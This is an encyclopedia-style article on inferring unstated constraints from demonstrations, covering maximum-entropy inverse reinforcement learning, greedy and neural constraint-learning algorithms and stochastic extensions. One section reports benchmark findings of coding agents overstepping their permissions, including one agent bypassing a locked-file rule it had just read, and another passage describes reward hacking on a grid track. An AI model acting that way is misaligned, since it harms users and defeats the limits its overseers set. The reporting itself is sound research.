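# Learning constraints from demonstrations

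## Rewards, constraints and learning them from behaviour

Learning constraints from demonstrations is a problem in machine learning and robotics. The aim is to use recordings of people or machines doing a task acceptably, and some knowledge of their goal, to infer the rules they followed. For example, a driver wants to arrive soon but also stays under the speed limit and leaves a gap to the car in front. A program given only the destination and the value of time would plan a faster trip that ignored these rules. Most such rules are unwritten, so researchers try to infer them from behaviour. Their main clue is that the demonstrators passed up ways to achieve their goal better.

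Most work on learning constraints from demonstrations dates from 2018 or later, and the terminology has not settled. Constraint inference, inverse constraint learning and inverse constrained reinforcement learning are names for much the same problem.

### A model of the task

Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward, the number the agent gains at each step, which encodes its goal. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return, where the return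 is the discounted sum of rewards along a path.

Suppose a walker wants to get from a gate to a door and can either cross the lawn in 4 steps or go around it in 6. Each step has a reward of −1, and its outcome is deterministic. Crossing earns a total of −4 and going around earns −6, so the optimal policy is to cross, but the people we observe go around.

### Hard limits, penalties and budgets

A constrained Markov decision process keeps a second account beside the reward. A cost function c attaches a number to each state and action, and a budget d caps the total:

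maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over the randomness in the task and the policy. The cost c is separate from the walker's penalty for each step, which is part of the reward. In the lawn example, c might be 1 for a trip that touches the grass and 0 for any other.

A hard constraint is a limit that an agent may never cross. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero is a hard constraint, because a single costly step would exceed it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, replace the cost function with a set of forbidden states. A path is valid if it avoids all of them and invalid otherwise.

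"Soft constraint" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always specify which one they use. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, mean that each violation carries a penalty, and the agent tries to keep the total penalty low while it pursues its goal. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, mean a limit that holds on average. Their example is the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint would apply this limit to every trip, while a soft one applies it to the average over trips, so some trips may use 5 units if enough others use less. They prefer the averaged version for environments with randomness, where an agent can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero.

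An agent can act differently depending on whether a constraint is a hard rule, a penalty or a budget. Suppose the way round a lawn grows from 6 steps to 8, and a walker always takes the best permitted option. Under a hard rule against walking on the grass, the walker goes round in both cases. Under a penalty of 3 steps per crossing, crossing counts as 7 steps (4 across the lawn plus the penalty), so the walker goes round when the detour is 6 steps and crosses when it is 8. Under a budget of one crossing in ten trips, the walker crosses on a tenth of trips in both cases. Operations researchers knew of a similar difference long before anyone tried to learn constraints. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, from 1989, compares a limit on long-run average cost that must hold with probability one against a limit on its expected value. The two limits are equivalent for some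 classes of problem, but for many nontrivial ones they permit different policies and lead to different best policies.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Constraint inference grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. Kalman posed this problem for control systems in 1964. Ng and Russell brought it to Markov decision processes in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. There are a great many such rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

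Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out the exact extent of the ambiguity in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), for agents that favour better actions but give every action some chance. Take the policy π that such an agent follows, and pick any number v(s) you like for each state. Exactly one reward then makes π the agent's best policy and v(s) the value of being in state s:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

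where λ sets how much the agent randomises and s′ is the next state. A count of unknowns gives the intuition. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k entries. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one, and so n entries remain free. At the fork beside the lawn there are two actions. The share of walkers who take each one reveals a single number, the gap in value between them, and that number cannot show whether the grass is unpleasant or the path attractive.

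More observations of the same kind do not help, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy. However, Cao and colleagues also proved that a reward can be recovered up to a constant by observing two agents that share it but have different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics. Later work still starts from the negative result. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the logarithm of the observed policy is itself a reward that fits perfectly, although it only restates the behaviour without explaining it.

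### The probability of a path

People are not perfect optimisers, and a learner needs some account of how often they fall short. The usual one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many probability distributions over paths would match the demonstrators' average behaviour on whatever features the learner measures, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further preference. For tasks without chance, this maximum-entropy model gives each path the probability

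P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

For the lawn, exp(−4) is 0.0183 and exp(−6) is 0.0025, so the probability of crossing is 0.0183 / (0.0183 + 0.0025), or 88%. With no rule in force, the model predicts that about one walker in eight goes around it.

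The 88% figure depends on the units of reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the exponent as βR. A demonstrator with a large β optimises carefully, and one with β = 0 moves at random. The model predicts crossing 88% of the time at β = 1, but 73% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 2. A learner that assumes the wrong β will therefore miscalculate how unlikely a detour is.

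The formula has decent but not overwhelming support as a description of people. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 held-out trips. The model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a simple prediction of the fastest route. Researchers have kept the formula largely because it is easy to work with, and Shah and colleagues still build on it in 2026.

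Gleave and Toyer show that when chance affects the outcome of actions, maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, because it treats luck as part of the agent's choice. Causal entropy avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two methods give the same result in a task without chance, such as the lawn.

Economists reached the same model from different assumptions, which affects how to interpret a broken rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and economists' dynamic discrete choice models yield identical choice probabilities once both use the same scale. In the machine-learning version, the agent randomises. In the economists' version, the agent always picks the best option, but which option is best depends partly on passing considerations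 that the observer cannot see. Recorded states and actions cannot distinguish the two accounts, however much data is collected. We therefore can't tell whether the one walker in eight who takes the long way with no rule in force is careless or has a reason.

### The constraint inference problem

Suppose five walkers in a row go round the lawn. If they choose independently, the model without a rule gives this a probability of about 1 in 40,000. The model is missing something. We could change the reward so that grass is unpleasant, or keep the reward and add a rule. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell from behaviour whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. They follow the usual approach of taking the reward as given and using the constraint to explain whatever the reward does not.

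Scobee and Sastry gave the problem its standard statement. The learner starts with a nominal model, which is the task as the learner knows it before adding any constraint, including its reward. The learner also has demonstrations from an agent who was acting under further constraints. The problem is to find the most likely set of constraints that, added to the nominal model, would explain the demonstrations. In their formulation a constraint is a set of forbidden state-action pairs, which can rule out a place, a kind of move or any situation with a certain feature. Adding a constraint set C changes the path formula to

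P(path | C) = exp(R(path)) × 1[path avoids C] / Z(C)

where the bracket is 1 for a path that avoids everything in C and 0 for any other, and Z(C) sums over the permitted paths only. Forbid the grass, and going round becomes the only path left. Its probability rises from 12% to 100%, and the five detours stop being a surprise. How to search through the possible sets C is a matter for the algorithms, the first of which came with the same paper.

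Nominal models are either generic or based on an earlier state of the environment. Scobee and Sastry describe a generic model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular road adds a limit of 100 km/h, and a particular engine adds a limit of 4 m/s². The term "constraint" therefore covers both what the law forbids and what the machine cannot do, and the demonstrations look the same in either case. As an example of the second kind of model, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later walks to detect a new obstacle in it.

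Constraints can also be inferred without the maximum-entropy model. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), by Chou and colleagues, relies on the simpler argument that if a demonstration is optimal and safe, any path that does better on the task and satisfies all the known constraints must violate the unknown one. If the demonstrator is somewhat worse than optimal, a path is still evidence when it beats the demonstration by more than the demonstrator's possible error. For constraints that set a budget, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a proof that if some action would have earned more reward than the expert's, the expert's cumulative cost must already have reached the threshold. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu use a learned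 model of the dynamics to generate higher-reward behaviour close to each demonstration. They treat this behaviour as examples of what the unknown constraint forbids, so nobody has to carry out unsafe behaviour to obtain them.

All of these arguments assume that the reward is known. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) defends this assumption for robots, whose task is often just to find the shortest or quickest path, and adds that the reward must contain no penalty for breaking the unknown rule. The assumption is harder to accept for people. Shah and colleagues call it problematic in real settings and point to drivers who face the same speed limits and lane boundaries but differ in whether they want the shortest route or the prettier one. If the walkers by the lawn go round it because they like the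 flower beds, a learner that assumes they only want to take the fewest steps will infer a prohibition that does not exist.

Researchers disagree about what an inferred constraint is. Some see it as a limit that behaviour never crosses, some as something people weigh against their goals, and some as only a penalty in the reward. Others hold that it should extend no further than the demonstrations prove, or that it should be a statement people can read. They also disagree about what demonstrations can determine, what a violation means, and whether inferred constraints hold in new situations.

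## Why the rules behind everyday tasks cannot all be written down

All of these views assume that a description of a task leaves out most of the rules for doing it acceptably. Someone who asks for a quick lift to the station does not add that the driver should stop at red lights. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) split an instruction into "do this" and "do not do that". The first part is usually easy to turn into a reward, such as a penalty for each minute of travel. The second is harder, because people rely on what the paper calls "unwritten and unspoken constraints".

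In their example, a traveller can reach a goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion lives on it, and the simulator used to train the program leaves the lion out. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. This detour, like the walkers' way round the lawn, is the clue that a rule is missing.

### Counting the cases

Many omitted rules also depend on context. The standard example, from *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is the gap a car should leave when merging onto a highway. The gap can be smaller in good weather with slow, heavy traffic, but must be larger in bad weather with fast, sparse traffic.

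If speed, traffic and weather each take two values, there are eight possible situations, and the example covers only two of them. The other six include slow, heavy traffic in the rain and fast, heavy traffic on a clear day. Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, situations for the rules to cover, and twenty give more than a million. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) describes the same growth for a robot in a room full of objects. A person may or may not care about each object, so each added object doubles the number of possible preferences.

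This arithmetic somewhat overstates the difficulty. If each of the ten features changed the gap by a fixed amount regardless of the others, a base value and ten adjustments would cover all 1,024 cases. Allowing every pair of features to interact would add 45 numbers, for a total of 56. A rule-writer needs all 1,024 only if any combination can require its own gap. The more serious problem is that the count covers only the ten features someone has listed, which may not include an ambulance coming up behind or a mattress in the road.

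### Side effects and incomplete contracts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. It would cause even a large disruption to save a tiny amount of time. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption.

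"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings, so that the designer need not list everything it should leave alone. If the penalty measured any difference from the starting state, the robot would try to stop other people from changing things too. It would be better to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. The paper suggests that learning the penalty could be a promising alternative. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, so what a robot learns about it in one task might carry over to others.

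Economists and lawyers had met the same difficulty in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the ideal of a complete contingent contract, which would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, though it looks complete. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and working out and drafting the terms costs more than it is worth. Courts cannot verify some events. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match these reasons to causes of faulty reward functions and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

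Human contracts work even though they are incomplete. A worker paid for each box moved will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract does not mention it, because law and custom supply implied terms. A worker who broke the vase would expect to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot with only the written reward has no such terms to go by. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult norms as people do, where a norm is a rule that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. They think that loading a community's norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right answer varies so much. The boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the patients might hold the vase sacred.

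The analogy has weakened in one respect since 2018, because language models can now draft and read very long lists of terms cheaply. The cost of drafting therefore matters less, but it is still difficult to foresee what the terms should cover.

### Rules visible in the surroundings

People forget to mention what they want left alone partly because it usually is left alone. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used this to infer preferences from a single snapshot. Suppose a robot enters a room where Alice has been walking about for some time, and a fragile vase in the middle is still intact. Alice probably took care to avoid it.

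For each candidate reward, their algorithm works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state:

P(state | reward) = Σ P(path | reward), summed over all paths that end in that state

The causal-entropy version of the maximum-entropy model gives the probability of each path. An intact vase is likely if the reward penalises broken vases, and less likely if the reward doesn't depend on vases. We can infer almost nothing from the snapshot about whether Alice likes walking on carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

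In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase without any instruction to do so. It also learned that some changes are welcome. In one room, it replaced a toy train's battery to keep the train running, even when its stated task was only to reach a door. Two general penalties on change, of the kind Amodei and colleagues had discussed, failed at this because they penalized using up the battery. However, the experiments assumed that the robot knew the dynamics and had a hand-written list of features. That list included the number of broken vases, so a person had already identified vases as relevant.

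### The case for writing rules down

Many rules are written down, including some about gaps between cars. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least twice that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. Because the gap is measured in seconds, the distance grows with speed, from about 44 metres at 80 km/h to 61 metres at 110 km/h. Two sentences therefore cover the full range of speeds and weather. The Code is less definite about congestion. It recommends merging in turn at very low speed, but only if "safe and appropriate", which drivers must judge for themselves.

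AI developers also publish long documents of principles for their models to follow. The models have learned from a great deal of text about manners, law and safety, so unlike the box-moving robot of 2016, they do not start from nothing. A current language model could easily explain why a mover should walk around a vase.

Some rules could be written down, but nobody has made the effort. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviews 80 safety and security benchmarks for AI agents and finds that most do not state the requirements they test. It argues that where mistakes have serious consequences, people can reason only about requirements in a form they can check.

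### Tests of AI agents on unstated requirements

Language models may already know the relevant norms, but agents built on them can still miss requirements that users leave out. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones to listen to a podcast, one earbud each. The sound is in stereo and set mostly to one side, so the agent should correct these settings as well as connect the earphones. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks and met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average.

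The 48.3% does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also did not let agents ask questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Their analysis of 156 partial failures is more informative. Agents often acted without first looking for the facts that would have revealed the requirement, and knowing a norm does little to help an agent that has not noticed that the norm applies.

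Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, took 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, varying how much the user left out. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest description of the target, this fell to 8.6%. Across the five combinations of agent and model, between 27.0% and 46.3% of all runs touched the wrong object or went further than the job required. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

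Stating the limits can greatly reduce how often an agent oversteps them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent had permission to do. A typical task was to tidy a folder that held some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. The agent overstepped in 15.8% to 21.1% of runs when the prompt left out the permissions and in 0% to 3.9% when it included them, depending on the underlying language model.

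That is the best evidence here for written rules, but the size of the effect depends on the tasks. When Qu and colleagues randomly varied five aspects of the scenarios for one model, the difference shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The software around the model mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another benchmark of coding agents, reports that permission rules combined with purpose-built tools cut boundary violations by up to 52%.

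Agents sometimes break a written rule even after reading it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had a language model play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent needed to change a file and found it locked. The three agents got around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. This result is hard to interpret because an agent could reasonably take the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo added a line to the project's instructions that forbade editing or unlocking such files. Two of the agents then stopped getting around the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then looked for ways around it.

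In another scenario the user only asked questions, but the agents still edited files in 6 to 31 sessions out of 100. These counts are less certain, because a human reviewer's labels implied that only about 55% of the flagged cases were real violations. The figure is this low because the reviewer did not count edits to comments and documentation, while the automated judge did, as its instructions required. People seldom state whether an agent may add a comment when asked only a question.

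### What demonstrations add

None of these tests gave the agents demonstrations, so the tests cannot show whether demonstrations would have helped. In principle, demonstrations can supply what a written rule leaves to judgement. For example, the Highway Code leaves drivers to judge what is safe and appropriate when merging, but recordings of drivers merging in slow traffic in the rain show which gaps they accepted.

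Demonstrations are also useful when a rule is easy to state but hard to turn into a calculation. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid ground that would flip it over. To apply this rule, a planner needs a precise function of the terrain and the vehicle's motion. An expert's routes show which ground the expert avoided, but the limit inferred from them depends partly on the expert's vehicle.

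Text and demonstrations can be used together. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* uses a language model to infer which preferences would explain why a person behaved differently in two similar scenes. The behaviour narrows a list of possible preferences that would otherwise be too long to search. Other researchers try to recover the rules themselves as statements people can read.

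Written rules and a person's behaviour can both miss the same case. In one of the rooms built by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken but directly on the robot's. Her behaviour therefore gave no evidence about the vase, and the robot walked through it. A written rule about vases would have prevented this, but only if someone had thought to write one. The general penalties on change did protect the vase, but they also blocked changes that people want, such as the new battery. Even where Alice did steer around a vase, her route does not show whether she would have broken it to get medical equipment to a patient in time.

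## First view: rules are limits that behaviour never crosses

The simplest view is that an inferred rule is a hard constraint, so Alice would not have broken the vase for any reason. Her behaviour is evidence of where the constraint lies. Scobee and Sastry turned this view into an algorithm in 2019. Researchers have since extended it to neural networks, environments with randomness, and simulated robots and cars.

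### A few prohibitions instead of a complicated reward

Scobee and Sastry argue that a simple reward with a few prohibitions often describes behaviour more compactly than a reward alone. "Reach the door in as few steps as you can, but keep off the grass" fully describes how the walkers by the lawn behave. To get the same behaviour from a reward alone, we would have to choose a penalty for stepping on the grass. In the maximum-entropy model, 27% of walkers still cross with a penalty of 3 steps, and about 1% cross with a penalty of 6.6. If the detour then grows from 6 steps to 10, about 35% cross with the 6.6 penalty, so we would have to raise it, whereas the prohibition could stay the same.

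Their example is a self-driving car that must avoid pedestrians, a requirement they find more natural to express as a limit than as a penalty. They do not measure how compact either description is, so the claim rests on examples like this one. It is convincing for collisions and speed limits, but less so for the gap between merging cars, because a ban on short gaps would still need a minimum distance.

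### The likelihood of a rule

If the demonstrators act independently, the probability of all N demonstrations under a set of rules C is the product of their path probabilities:

P(demonstrations | C) = Π ( exp(R(path)) × 1[path avoids C] ) / Z(C)ᴺ

Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate sets as equally probable beforehand, so the most probable set is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. The rewards in the formula don't depend on C, so only the brackets and Z(C) affect the comparison. If any demonstration enters C, its bracket is 0 and so is the whole product. Otherwise every bracket is 1, and a smaller Z(C) makes the demonstrations more likely. Z(C) sums over only the permitted paths, so it shrinks with each path that a rule forbids. Forbidding a path therefore raises the probability of every remaining path by the same factor.

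The best set of rules therefore forbids paths with the greatest total probability under the nominal model, while allowing every path that a demonstrator took. A rule against walking backwards to the door would exclude almost no probability, since hardly anyone would do that even without the rule.

Suppose all ten walkers go round the lawn. Without a rule, each detour has a probability of 0.119, so the probability of all ten is about 1 in 1.7 billion. If the grass is forbidden, each detour has a probability of 1, and so do all ten together. The prohibition therefore makes the data about 1.7 billion times more likely, a factor of 8.4 per walker.

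That figure depends heavily on how carefully we assume people optimise. The prohibition makes the data about 500,000 times more likely with β = 0.5, and about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ times more likely with β = 2. The figure also compares the rule only with having no rule, and a liking for the flower beds could explain the ten detours equally well. A single crossing reduces the likelihood of the rule to zero, even if 999 other walkers went round. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations without violations, and they hope later work will relax this requirement.

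### The greedy algorithm

A learner that could forbid anything would forbid every state and action that no demonstrator used, because this makes the demonstrations most probable. If all ten walkers happened to keep to the left of the path, the learner would forbid the right side. One remedy is to allow only rules from a library of plausible ones. Another is to penalise large sets of rules, but the learner would then have to compare every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible rules.

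Scobee and Sastry instead add one small rule at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each candidate, calculate the share of paths in the current model that would touch it at least once.
2. Set aside any candidate that a demonstration touches, and add the remaining one with the largest share to the set of rules.
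3. Recalculate the path probabilities with the new rule in force, and repeat.
4. Stop when a new rule would bring the model's predictions closer to the demonstrations by less than a chosen threshold, and leave that rule out.

The first step counts each path once, however often it passes through the same cell. An earlier procedure by Ziebart and colleagues counted total visits, which would exaggerate the importance of a cell that a few paths cross repeatedly.

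The stopping rule measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ q(path) × log( q(path) / P(path) )

q is the share of demonstrations that took a path, and P is the probability the model gives that path. In the lawn example, D is log(1/0.119) = 2.13 without a rule and 0 with one. This drop is far above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, so the algorithm adds the rule. If the garden also had a 10-step path that nobody took, forbidding it would lower D by only 0.02, so the algorithm would stop without forbidding it.

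They chose this measure over the likelihood itself because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. As a result, the stopping rule does not account for the amount of evidence. One walker who goes round the lawn produces the same drop of 2.13 as ten do, so the algorithm would forbid the grass after watching a single person, even though one walker in eight takes the detour without a rule. More demonstrations help because, if there is no rule, someone will soon cross the grass and rule out the candidate constraint. In their simulations, using fewer than ten demonstrations with a very low threshold produced many false rules.

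Choosing the best set of several rules at once is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which has no known fast solution. Adding rules greedily comes reasonably close. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rules, the algorithm has removed at least this fraction of the probability that the best possible set of i rules would remove:

1 − ((i − 1) / i)ⁱ

The fraction is 75% for two rules and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee covers only the amount of probability removed, not whether the rules are the ones the demonstrators followed.

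### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 9 by 9 cells, where an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by a short route. The true rules forbade certain cells, moves and features. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified constraints of all three kinds. The method can find only rules against things the demonstrators would otherwise be likely to do, so it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make.

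They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide and learned the reward from walks without the obstacle, so the algorithm only had to explain what changed when the obstacle was there. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but marked only some of its squares, which were enough to make walks through the others unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but might also have marked more empty squares.

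This is a modest success on an easy problem. The only obstacle was a physical object that everybody had the same reason to avoid. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about social rules, which people can break.

### Replacing the list of candidates with a neural network

The greedy algorithm needs a finite list of states and actions, and the probability of each transition. Neither is available for a simulated robot whose state is 113 continuous numbers. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements. They replaced the list with a classifier, a neural network ζ that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means "permitted". The value for a whole path is the product of the values for its steps, so one forbidden step brings it close to 0. This product replaces the bracket in the likelihood formula.

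Training alternates between a policy and the classifier. The learner first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current classifier. It then runs this policy, compares the resulting paths with the demonstrations, and changes the network's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the learner's own paths)

where ∇ log ζ is the direction that most increases log ζ for a path. The first term raises ζ wherever the expert went, and the second lowers it wherever the learner goes. In the example with the lion, the first policy takes the lower bridge because it is quicker. No expert did so, and therefore ζ falls on that bridge and the next policy takes the upper one. Now the learner's paths match the expert's, the two terms cancel, and the classifier stops changing.

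A network trained on little data could still forbid far too much, so Anwar and colleagues add a penalty whenever ζ is below 1. Like the threshold in the greedy algorithm, the penalty is meant to explain the demonstrations with as few prohibitions as possible.

They train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost that makes the best policy just meet its budget. The policy maximises reward minus λ times the cost, where the cost of a path is 1 − ζ. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget, which increases the penalty for violations, and falls while it is under budget. A hard constraint would need a budget of zero, but no policy could meet that because ζ never quite reaches 1, so every path has some cost. They therefore allow a very small budget. This means that although the constraint is hard in the theory, training enforces a soft version that limits only the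 average cost.

Training a new policy after every change to the classifier would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse paths from an earlier policy for several updates. They weight each step by the ratio of its new ζ to its old one. Once the earlier policy becomes too unreliable, they stop updating the classifier and train a new policy. Results on a simulated robot got worse when they left out either the weights or the early stop.

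Later work found a weakness in the classifier's training. When the learner and the expert visit the same states, one term labels them forbidden and the other permitted. According to a 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, these conflicting updates slow training and can lead the network to classify safe states as unsafe. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning*, from the same year, first picks out the learner's states that are most reliably forbidden, then trains the classifier only on those and the demonstrations.

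### Preventing reward hacking

Anwar and colleagues used their method against reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. Their agent moves along a rectangular track on an 11 by 11 grid and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a dollar tile. The designer wants it to travel clockwise round the track. An agent trained on the reward alone steps on and off a single dollar tile and earns more than an agent that completes laps.

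One 200-step demonstration was enough to prevent this. The designer did not have to foresee the trick. The learner found it by maximising the reward, and the classifier then ruled it out because the expert had never done it. But this case is easy, because the agent can only move clockwise or anticlockwise, so forbidding anticlockwise movement solves the problem.

Anwar and colleagues also tested two simulated robots, a two-legged half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. Both earn reward for distance and move backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden rule forbade going more than 3 units behind the starting point. With 10 demonstrations for the half-cheetah and 45 for the ant, the learner earned about as much reward as the expert.

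The tests showed that the approach works in large, continuous state spaces, but not that the likelihood formula was responsible, because an adversarial method did equally well on the track and both robots. That method trains a network to tell the expert from the learner and adds the result to the reward as a penalty. The two methods differed only when the learned constraints were transferred to new robots. The entropy bonus in policy training was also set to zero in the tests, although the proof relies on it to recover the maximum-entropy model.

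### Environments with randomness

Both methods use a path formula that is exact only when actions have deterministic results. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a risky shortcut, and a similar example shows how it affects constraint inference. Suppose the short way to the door runs across a frozen pond. It takes 4 steps if the ice holds, but half the time the ice breaks, which is as bad as taking another 100 steps. The safe way takes 6 steps.

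The obvious extension of the formula multiplies exp(R) by the probability of the chance events along the path. A lucky crossing then has weight 0.5 × exp(−4), or 0.0092, and the safe way has weight exp(−6), or 0.0025. An unlucky crossing has almost no weight. The formula predicts that 79% of walkers will cross safely, which is impossible if the ice holds only half the time.

Nearly all real walkers would take the safe way. This formula makes that behaviour improbable, so a learner using it would infer a rule against crossing the pond, even though the walkers were only being sensible. Causal entropy corrects the error by weighting each choice by its expected reward. Setting out across the ice has an expected reward of −54, so the model predicts that almost nobody will do it, even without a rule.

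McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the greedy algorithm on causal entropy. They also had to change what a hard constraint means. If every step carries some chance of slipping, a rule that forbids any risk of entering a cell could leave an agent with nowhere to go. They use chance constraints, which limit the risk of each step:

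P(next state is x | current state, action) ≤ ψ(x)

ψ is the largest permitted risk of entering state x, so 0 forbids any risk and 1 imposes no limit. The algorithm sets ψ to the largest risk of entering x that any demonstrator accepted, unless this would leave some nearby state with no permitted action. The agent may still enter a forbidden state by chance, but it never takes more than the permitted risk.

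McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the seven other directions, and they set ψ to 0.25 for every forbidden cell. The rule therefore allows an agent to pass next to a forbidden cell, with about a 1.4% chance of slipping into it, but not to head straight for the cell, with a 90% chance of entering it. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the first five constraints the algorithm selected were true. The sixth was a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited, while true constraints further out remained undetected. Because ψ was fixed in advance, the test did not check whether the algorithm could learn how much risk people accept.

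The running time of this algorithm grows with the cube of the number of states, so it cannot handle continuous ones. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) combines causal entropy with neural networks. A network learns features that describe each state and action, and the learner gives each feature a cost. The cost rises if the feature appears more often in the learner's paths than in the expert's. The paper proves that training converges for small problems with a finite table of states, but the proof does not cover the neural version.

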